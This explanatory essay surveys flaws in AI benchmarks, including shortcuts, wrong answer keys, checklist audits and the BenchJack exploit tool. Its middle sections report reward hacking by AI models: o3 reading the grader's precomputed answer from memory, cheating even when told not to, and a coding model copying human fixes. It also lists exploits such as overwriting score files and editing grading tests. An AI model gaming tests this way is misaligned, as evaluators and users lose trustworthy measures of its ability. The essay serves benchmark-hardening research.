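Zhu and colleagues audited other people's benchmarks and recorded no vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues later passed nearly every task in all three without solving any. These misses are harder to attribute to incentives, because the first team was using a checklist to look for flaws and stood to gain from finding them.

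However, trivial baselines were easy to run and well known by 2018, and benchmark papers from 2023 and 2024 still rarely report them. The one exception in Zhu and colleagues' audit was GAIA, a test for general assistants, whose paper reported how a search engine did. SWE-bench, WebArena, τ-bench and OSWorld all came out in those two years without a trivial baseline.

Anyone who has reported a multiple-choice score knows to compare it with guessing, and the τ-bench team would have needed only to ask what the equivalent was for their own tasks. This makes it less persuasive for defenders of the view to reply that the older tests hid part of a question from a trained classifier, and that it takes some imagination to see an empty reply as the equivalent for an agent.

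Lack of method therefore explains some shortcuts much better than others. An empty agent submits no code, so it would score zero on SWE-Lancer and would not expose the problem with the ZIP archive. To find that problem, someone had to know how ZIP files work and think to use that knowledge against the grader, and no standard test in 2024 would have led a designer to it. For τ-bench, the technique existed, but the field was not in the habit of applying it to agents.

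### Have the checklists changed later benchmarks?

If ignorance were the main problem, publishing a checklist should help. No study seems to have compared benchmarks from before and after one appeared, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Outsiders can submit assessments to the website for the 2025 checklist, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, but all ten listed there are by the checklist's own team. Developers can also submit their benchmarks to the BetterBench website, but this gives little indication of how many used the checklist while building one.

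Three of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues broke, SWE-bench Pro, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, are newer than the 2025 checklist. On each, an exploit passed almost every task. In FrontierSWE, an agent could write a winning score into the file from which the harness later read the result. The checklist covers keeping agents away from the answers but has no item specifically about who can write the score, so a team could have followed it closely and still left this flaw in place.

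Wang and colleagues examined only three benchmarks, which they chose for their popularity or novelty, and they don't report whether the developers had used any checklist. The result shows that publishing good advice was not enough, but not whether following it works.

A single well-known test for shortcuts may spread more easily than a long list of tests. *AmericasNLI* (2021) introduced an inference dataset in Indigenous languages of the Americas, descended from SNLI and MultiNLI. Its developers knew about the flaw in those two datasets, and they trained models on the hypotheses alone. The best reached 44.23%, against about 33% for guessing. Nearly all the models trained without examples in these languages, or on translated examples, did better when given both sentences, so the developers concluded that the models were learning more than the clues in the hypotheses. They reported the shortcut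 in the paper and released the dataset without removing it.

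## The case for releasing early and repairing later

Benchmark designers may have been right to publish without first searching for shortcuts, though the arguments about rewards and methods both rest on the assumption that they should have searched. Software companies knowingly release programs with bugs, because an imperfect program is already useful and its users will run it in more ways than the developers could. Designers can likewise publish a benchmark, let other researchers find its faults, and repair the ones that matter.

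### Letting users find the faults

Few benchmarks attract enough users to justify a long search. Wang and colleagues count hundreds of new agent benchmarks in the past two years, and citations go mostly to a small minority. In the earlier worked example, a 150-hour search saved 50 teams an average of 600 hours in total. If only one benchmark in ten attracts 50 teams and the other nine attract nobody, searching all ten before release saves an average of 60 hours per benchmark, less than half the 150 hours each search takes. Searching only the benchmarks that become popular after release would take a tenth of the effort, although their first users would lose some time to the faults.

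Some faults are also very hard to find in advance, because a search with current AI agents can miss shortcuts that later agents will take. METR, which evaluates AI models, had tried out its tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks hard to cheat on. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that newer models cheated on them anyway.

Once many models have taken a test, their answers help to expose mistakes in it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Stronger models should match a question's stored answer more often than weaker ones if that answer is right, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the results for each question, one on the assumption that a very strong model would always match the stored answer and the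 other on the assumption that it never would, and flagged the questions that the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, after weighing the verdicts of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. Few designers could run 114 models before release, but a popular benchmark accumulates such results without any work from its designers.

But the comparison with software is weaker for false passes. People report bugs that cause them problems, and false fails cause problems for a benchmark's users by lowering their scores. False passes raise those scores, so users have less reason to look for them. Sierra's list of repairs to τ-bench fits this pattern, as it does not mention the silent agent. Land and Bikel's method can also miss false passes, because a question appears sound if stronger models are better at taking its shortcut.

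### More items or cleaner labels

Releasing early also makes sense only if a faulty benchmark is useful until someone repairs it. The best theoretical support comes from *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024). It considers a researcher who wants to know which of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories such as spam and not spam, is more accurate. The researcher can pay for a fixed number of human labels, some of which will be wrong. Researchers often collect several labels per item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt proved that, with a large enough budget, the researcher is more likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label each for more items.

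Suppose one classifier is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, each human label is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The researcher can afford 300 labels. With one label per item, the better classifier alone is right on 72 items on average, and the worse one alone is right on 42. The other items don't affect the comparison, because the classifiers give the same answer. A wrong label gives the point to the classifier that made the mistake, so the better one scores 80% of the 72 and 20% of the 42, or 66 points, and the worse one scores 48.

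| | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 300 | 100 |
| Final labels that are correct | 80% | 89.6% |
| Better classifier's points, on average | 66 | 23 |
| Worse classifier's points, on average | 48 | 15 |
| Chance that the better classifier wins | about 95% | about 89% |

Cleaner labels give the better classifier a larger advantage per item, but with only 100 items, luck is more likely to overturn it.

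The theorem assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong, that finding another item to label costs almost nothing, and that the researcher cares about which classifier is better, not its exact accuracy. It also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right, and that items don't vary too much in how hard they are to label. Dorner and Hardt proved the result only for large budgets, but they also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and a single label per item was consistently best.

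The theorem's condition about cost is a problem for agent benchmarks. An image to label may be almost free, but each τ-bench task took several rounds of writing and testing, so a team that skipped its search for shortcuts could not triple the number of tasks in the time it saved. The theorem still shows that the most careful labelling isn't always the best use of a budget, so designers need not always remove every error they can.

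### Rankings that survive a new test set

Experiments with image classifiers also suggest that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then reran models from about a decade of research.

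Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Under this formula, models that scored 80% and 75% on the old test would score about 69% and 63% on the new one. The old scores greatly overstated how well the models recognised new photographs, but they mostly ranked the models correctly. The exceptions were models with similar scores. The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

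*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that the scientific value of benchmarks lies in their rankings, since scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. It cites a harder test called ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images and made as unlike ImageNet as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

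Wrong labels seem to do limited damage too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the part most researchers test on, are wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' scores on the original labels with their scores on corrected ones. For the weaker half of the models, the two scores rose closely together. The relation was looser for the best models, several of which agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Label errors therefore matter most when models are nearly as accurate as the labels, which is also when companies compete over small differences.

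Two newer benchmarks include similar tests. One is *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests model safety across countries. Researchers flipped its grading labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the average correlation between the original and resulting rankings stayed between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers add that this does "not rule out systematic bias".

*Robobench* (2025), a benchmark of planning for robots, shows that the effect of a flaw on model rankings can depend on the type of flaw. When its developers corrupted up to 10% of the steps in the reference plans for 30 tasks, three leading models kept their order. When they deleted steps instead, the tasks became easier to complete, and two models about four points apart could change places.

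None of this shows that a benchmark with shortcuts still ranks models correctly. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures, and copying a procedure can reproduce its shortcuts. If new crowd workers had written another SNLI test from the same instructions, they would probably have used "nobody" in their contradictions again, and a model that relied on the word would have done well on both tests.

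Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which a score predicts performance on new data. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. A benchmark with a shortcut can meet all three. For example, the agent that does nothing would pass about 38% of any new set of airline tasks if the same share of requests were forbidden.

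Image classifiers also have fewer ways to cheat than agents do, because they can only output a label. The Max Planck essay itself warns that the old stability of model rankings doesn't extend to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

### When errors favour one system

Shortcuts break Dorner and Hardt's condition about accurate labels. Suppose that, for the same two classifiers and 300 items, the labels are wrong on 30% of the 72 items that only the better classifier gets right, and never wrong on the 42 that only the worse one gets right. The better classifier now scores about 50 points on these items and the worse one about 64, even though 81% of the labels on them are still correct, slightly more than before.

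More data makes this worse. With 3,000 items, the better classifier averages 504 points to the worse one's 636, and is even less likely to win by chance. Dorner and Hardt mention that this could happen, for example, if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and so learned the test set's mistakes.

For agents, the effect of shortcuts on the ranking depends on how often each system takes them. Suppose agent A can solve 60 of 100 tasks and agent B can solve 50. If both pass 30% of the tasks they can't solve by cheating, they score 72 and 65, and the order is still right. If only B cheats, it scores 65 to A's 60, and it would overtake A by cheating successfully on just over 20% of its unsolved tasks.

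Land and Bikel found that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, matched wrong answer keys in preference benchmarks 38% of the time on average. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on the leaderboard of one of these benchmarks, matched them 78% of the time. It may have been trained on the test data by accident, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from its answers. Either way, the errors give it an advantage that its rivals mostly lack.

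### What better tests did to SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and grades its code change with tests written by the project's developers. Its two popular smaller versions are Lite, with 300 tasks, and Verified, with 500 tasks that professional developers reviewed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked whether changes that passed the tests had fixed the bugs. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, then ran these on the agents' changes and on the human fixes. If an agent's change and the human fix behaved differently, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

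Resolving one bug report meant making a plotting library handle missing data in its two inputs. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing data, so an agent's change passed even though it crashed when only one did.

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong changes among passes on those tasks | 170 of 599 (28.4%) | 92 of 584 (15.7%) |
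| Wrong passes found in total | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The totals also include passes that SWE-bench gave because its software misread the test logs. The percentages of wrong changes apply only to the few tasks with inadequate tests, so they don't mean that 15.7% of all passes on Verified were wrong. In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu puts the change in Verified's rankings at 24% of the leaderboard's top 50, but the paper covers 45 agents.

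The percentages make these results look more damaging to the case for early release than they are. Most of the changes in rank were small. On Lite, the first six agents kept their places and no agent moved more than three positions. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, and correcting seven wrong passes for Amazon's agent and three for devlo left them tied at 53.6%. An error of that size matters to a company that wants to advertise first place, but it would hardly mislead a researcher who wants to know roughly how good the agents are.

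UTBoost also depended on the benchmark being public. Its developers needed agents' changes to compare with the human fix, so they could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed. Writing the new tests cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees. The professional developers who had earlier reviewed Verified missed all 26 of its inadequately tested tasks.

The false passes in this study seem to come mostly from agents that tried to fix the bug and got it partly wrong. All the agents make such mistakes, which helps explain why correcting the false passes changed the rankings so little. An agent that deliberately exploits the tests could gain far more.

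### Models that cheat more than others

METR found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used shortcut solutions without anyone asking it to. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

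How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, METR caught an early version of the model cheating in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. Wang and colleagues report cheating in more than 30% of evaluation runs for both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR's published numbers don't support so broad a claim. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

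METR did not measure overall cheating rates for other models, but its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier ones. People who attempted the same tasks almost never cheated in these ways, even though METR paid them for high scores. Comparing o3 with an older model or a person therefore partly measures willingness to cheat.

Asking the model not to cheat had little effect. METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts on one task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 cheated in 16 of the 20 runs (80%) with the original prompt and in 19 of 20 (95%) when the prompt told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance.

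The problem has continued in newer models. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reports cheating in 16% or more of successful runs on tasks of at least eight hours. This single figure doesn't show how the models differ.

IQuest-Coder's developers claimed that the coding model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the human fix in the project's later history. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix, so its real ability lies between the two scores. Product Hunt's *IQuest Coder* page lists 76.2%. If that comes from a rerun without access to the history, the model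 could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied.

A shortcut like this one can be easy to close once people know about it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, deletes the later history before each test, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. But scores from runs with and without the history are not comparable, even though they carry the same benchmark's name.

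### Where early release is a reasonable bet

Early release is easiest to defend when a benchmark's errors depend little on which system is being tested. A research group comparing two prompts for the same model can rely on the results fairly well, because the model will probably take similar shortcuts with both. The results are less reliable for a buyer comparing models from two companies, since the companies may have trained their models very differently.

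The harm from a flawed benchmark also depends on how people use its scores. A student who picks the wrong one of two similar methods for an experiment loses a few days, but when a company chooses a product or a government judges a risk by the same score, a correction may come after the decision. Higher stakes also give developers more reason to train for the score, which makes the errors less random.

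Somebody also has to look for the faults and act on them. METR checks its runs for cheating and removes successful cheats from its reported results, but even these checks are unreliable. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared reading the unusually high-scoring runs with having another model look for cheating. Together the two methods found five cases, but only two of those were found by both. Correcting a benchmark also doesn't correct others that have copied from it, and Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied wrong answers from older ones.

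Even when a benchmark is small and actively maintained, there is little to gain from skipping the quickest checks. A single team that trusts a wrong score can lose more time than it takes to test the benchmark with an agent that does nothing.

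## What audits found in published benchmarks

Each of the three explanations fits some kinds of flaw better than others, so it matters which flaws published benchmarks contain. To find them, some auditors read a benchmark's paper and documentation and judge whether its makers followed good practice, while others run programs against the grader to see what it will accept. Reading takes less work and so covers more benchmarks, but only running programs against the grader can confirm that a shortcut works.

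### Audits that read the papers

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against BetterBench's 46 criteria. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks, but the paper's text and results use 46 and 24. Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and eight test other systems. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a result. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 otherwise. The team regarded an average of 10 as reasonably good.

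Across the 24 benchmarks, the average score was 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.7 for maintenance and only 6.1 for implementation, which includes evaluation code. For 17 of the benchmarks, the makers provided no easy way to reproduce the published results. For 14, they neither ran the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. AI companies often quote results on the two side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

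Most of these faults are unrelated to shortcuts. A benchmark can have clear documentation and a replication script and still give a passing score to an agent that does nothing. All criteria count equally, so a benchmark gets as many points for listing a contact person as for validating its grader. Reuel and colleagues also left subject experts to judge whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

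In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language model benchmarks. A model screened the results, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and read 445 papers.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Another problem, found in 12.3% of cases, was taking items only from data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk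 with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model could handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because judging a paper's validity argument is partly subjective. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The reviewers read the papers but didn't test any graders, so the review doesn't show how many of the 445 benchmarks have a working shortcut. It does show that nearly half of the papers passed peer review at a leading conference without an argument that their scores measured what they were meant to measure.

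### Ten agentic benchmarks against a checklist

Zhu and colleagues combined reading with experiments. They collected benchmarks that eight AI companies had quoted for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, added some that had won academic awards, and narrowed the list to 17 agentic ones. They then chose ten with public code that together covered every type of ability, and applied their checklist to those.

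Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. A benchmark failed if it missed even one item, so these totals don't show the large differences in how many items were missed. The table gives the number of missed items from the detailed scoring sheets.

| Benchmark | Task items missed (of 10) | Outcome items missed (of those that applied) | Reporting items missed (of 13) |
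|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6 | 5 of 10 | 7 |
| BIRD | 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 |
| GAIA | 4 | 0 of 2 | 6 |
| KernelBench | 2 | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| SWE-Lancer | 2 | 2 of 4 | 6 |
| OSWorld | 2 | 1 of 3 | 7 |
| MLE-bench | 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 |
| τ-bench | 0 | 4 of 8 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0 | 1 of 2 | 9 |
| Cybench | 0 | 0 of 2 | 4 |

MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven task-validity failures only because its instructions don't specify the versions of tools such as Python. That omission could cause an agent some trouble, but it doesn't give the agent a shortcut. Seven of the ten benchmarks therefore have room for improvement, but fewer than seven let an agent pass without the ability being tested.

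Zhu and colleagues also report that the makers of 80% of the benchmarks did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. The audit's scoring sheets support a narrower claim, that the makers of eight of the ten benchmarks gave no guidance on how to interpret scores in light of the flaws. Only four benchmarks lost the point awarded for discussing how the flaws might affect the results.

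The experiments tell us more than the totals. Apart from τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of new flaws in four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can change the tests that grade it | 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests are too narrow to expose wrong programs | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts padded, empty or wrong answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
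| OSWorld, browser section | The tasks depend on live websites, which changed | 28 points too low |

SWE-Lancer's flaw breaks task validity because an agent can succeed without programming. Exploiting the flaw requires deliberate cheating, so it may never have affected an ordinary score.

KernelBench has a flaw in outcome validity that lets incorrect programs pass without cheating. Its grader varied the numbers in the test inputs but not their size or their layout in memory. One program passed even though it could read uninitialized memory, because the tests never triggered this. Zhu and colleagues had a model write additional tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on programs from an earlier project. All those programs came from one automated system, so the 31 points may not apply to programs from other sources.

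WebArena also has an outcome-validity problem. An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks, because the judging model accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". In their main text, Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena's makers for not validating this judge, but in their scoring sheet they credit the makers with doing so.

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and its flaw made tasks harder to pass. The grader checked for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke when the sites changed. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a task validity problem because the benchmark's makers had not frozen the environment. The 28-point effect seems to be an upper limit, because 13 of 46 is 28% and an agent would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all 13 tasks. OSWorld has 369 tasks in total, so the broken ones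 could lower an agent's overall score by at most 3.5 points.

### An automated attacker

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published the most damaging audit so far. Their program, BenchJack, first identifies how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, and finally builds an exploit and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official software and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

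The table describes the eight classes and counts the benchmarks in which each was a main flaw. Four benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with this as a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 |
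| Remote code execution | The grader runs something the agent wrote | 2 |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that only resembles an answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The agent can satisfy the rules without doing the task | 1 |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions to the judging model | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | 0 |

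Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with more than 8,000 tasks in total. On nine of them, an exploit passed nearly every task without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary so much that the exploit worked fully only on the database section.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but they differ too much in severity for the total to be very informative. Some only make an attack easier and can't produce a false pass on their own. Most affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw does more damage than dozens of single-task flaws. Isolation failures were relatively rare, but they exposed every task in four benchmarks.

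The researchers then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits stopped working almost completely, but BenchJack attacked again and found others that a team testing only the originals would have missed. Only four of the patches had cut the share of tasks that could be passed with an exploit by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable.

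Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven results of patching to the benchmarks' original designs. If an agent and its grader run in the same process, a patch can block one exploit but can't separate the two. The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of patching and attacking, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each could still be passed with an exploit, and BenchJack found no exploits for WebArena and OSWorld. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because SWE-bench Pro improved even though the researchers list an isolation failure as one of its main flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes other repairs to that benchmark. In a new release, engineers hardened the shared grader and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

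Checklist scores were a poor guide to how easily a benchmark could be repaired. WebArena missed 11 of 20 validity items in Zhu and colleagues' assessment but could be fully patched, while SWE-bench Verified missed only one of 12 and could not be. The difficulty of repair also affects the incentive to search for shortcuts, because a team that waits until just before release may learn that it has to rebuild the harness, when an earlier search would have left time to change the design.

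### What attackers find without seeing the grader

BenchJack can read all of a benchmark's code before it attacks, so its results show what a well-informed attacker can do. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave attackers much less information. They told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, and showed the models the instructions but not the grader's code.

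The models could pass 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) from five benchmarks by cheating. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they could cheat on 13 of the 89 tasks (15%), whereas BenchJack's exploit for Terminal-Bench passed nearly all of them. A judging model distinguished cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers checked its verdicts on 49 of the tasks by hand and found no errors.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives a higher figure of 409 out of 1,860 tasks (22%). It reports 3,632 successful attacks, exactly as many as Zhong and colleagues, so the two papers probably describe the same attacks but count tasks differently. They shouldn't be treated as independent audits.

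Access to the grader's code can matter a great deal. On one KernelBench task, attackers found a particular exploit twice when they could read the code, and never in 49 attempts when they couldn't. This helps explain the gap between 15% and nearly 100%, though BenchJack also looked for a single exploit that would work on every task, while Zhong and colleagues' models attacked tasks one at a time. Many benchmarks publish their graders, so an ordinary agent may know more about the grader than attackers without access to its code, but less than attackers who can read it.

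Zhong and colleagues also repaired benchmarks by alternating attacks and patches, but added a third model that tried to solve each task honestly after every patch. If it failed, they withdrew the patch. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this lowered a stronger attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%. For KernelBench, they checked patches only against the reference solution to save time, and some patches blocked a legitimate programming tool that the reference solution didn't use. Patches that aren't checked against a variety of honest solutions can cause correct ones to fail.

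### Wrong answer keys in reasoning benchmarks

Most of the problems that audits have found in question-and-answer benchmarks are wrong answer keys. A wrong key usually causes a model's correct answer to be marked wrong, while a shortcut lets a model score well without the ability being tested, so the error rates for the two measure different problems with a benchmark.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found more than 9% of them faulty. After adjusting for the different number of questions in each subject, the paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

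In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors. Of these, 33 had the wrong answer in the key, 14 were unclear, and 4 had more than one right answer. In college chemistry, the makers' software had split some questions in the wrong place, so part of the question became the first answer option. One logic question had two equivalent formulas as options, but only one was marked correct.

Models usually scored lower on the faulty questions, as one would expect if they gave correct answers that the key marked wrong. In law and formal logic, though, some scored as well or better on them. Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the published answers, since knowledge of the subject wouldn't lead a model to choose a wrong answer that the key marked correct.

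The paper also reports large changes in rank after removing faulty questions, but these are weaker evidence than they look. Llama 3.1 405B rose from sixteenth to first in virology, with a score of 93%. Only 43 sound questions remained, so the models that shared fifth place with 91% were one question behind. In another subject, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if about 84 of the 100 were faulty, far more than the paper found in any subject, so something else must have gone wrong in those runs.

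Cleaning up answer keys can still reveal differences between models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). One result was GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the GSM8K primary-school word problems.

Suppose 5 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and one model solves all 95 sound questions while another solves 92. They score 95 and 92. The first model loses points only because of the bad keys, but the second also gets three sound questions wrong. Readers who know about the bad keys may blame them for those three failures too. Vendrow and colleagues found real failures of this kind, where the leading models of the time still got some elementary problems wrong.

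### Right answers without the intended reasoning

Shortcuts exist in reasoning benchmarks, but they are harder to define there. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reached the right answer but replaced the reasoning the question was meant to test with guessing, numerical search or trying candidates. A solution counted as a shortcut only if it replaced an essential step and left the answer without a proper justification, so using another method was not enough.

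One audit covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. Shortcuts appeared in 28.3% of solutions to the competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 2.2% in a separate set of easy problems. Among answers that earned credit, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model.

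Counting only properly derived answers changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary accuracy at 48.1%, followed by Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. Without the shortcuts, Kimi-K3 leads with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 drops to third with 38.0%, behind Gemini. But the procedure may have favored Gemini, which was one of the three models that judged the solutions. No model judged its own work, so a Gemini solution counted as a shortcut only if both other judges agreed, while two votes out of three were enough for most other models' solutions.

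To test the judges, Ren and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that the specialists found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds, but with these error rates, the judges undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions use one, and overcount them if fewer do. The judges flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so false alarms must be rarer there, but some of the lower rates for individual models could still be too high.

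The definition of a shortcut is also open to dispute. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size and searched nearby until it found primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so any set of primes with the right product must be the answer. Many people would call this a sensible solution, and the model passed fairly if the question is meant to test problem-solving. To test for a particular kind of derivation, the grader needs to look at more than the final answer.

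The researchers also told three of the strongest models not to take shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. Properly derived answers fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, but the models also gave up on some problems they could have solved properly.

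Changing the answer format may be an easier way to reduce shortcuts. PHYBench, a physics test whose answers are formulas, had a shortcut rate of 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A formula is harder to guess than a whole number, although the two tests also cover different subjects.

### Which way the errors point

If the incentive argument is right, audits should find few false passes by the models in the original paper, but many false fails and unused shortcuts. The audits found flaws in both directions:

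| Finding | Effect on scores | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack's exploits, SWE-Lancer's tests | Raise them | Under deliberate attack |
| Command-line tasks passed by cheating | Raise them | When researchers told models to cheat |
| KernelBench's narrow tests | Raise them | In ordinary use |
| Shortcuts in science questions | Raise them | In ordinary use |
| MMLU's wrong keys | Mostly lower them | In ordinary use |
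| OSWorld's changed websites | Lower them | In ordinary use, after release |

The incentive argument predicts the large number of unused shortcuts, but designers who didn't know how to look for shortcuts would also have left them in.

The false fails are weaker evidence than they seem. OSWorld's tasks broke because websites changed after its release, so they can't show that its makers tolerated failures. Some of MMLU's errors came from software that misread exam papers, and these are hard to attribute to a motive.

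KernelBench's false passes make the benchmark look easier, but they don't count against the prediction, which concerns the models that authors tested before release. The programs that Zhu and colleagues retested came from a later project. More recent graders also pass incorrect solutions. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the graders for 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, gave full marks to the reference fix with one part missing.

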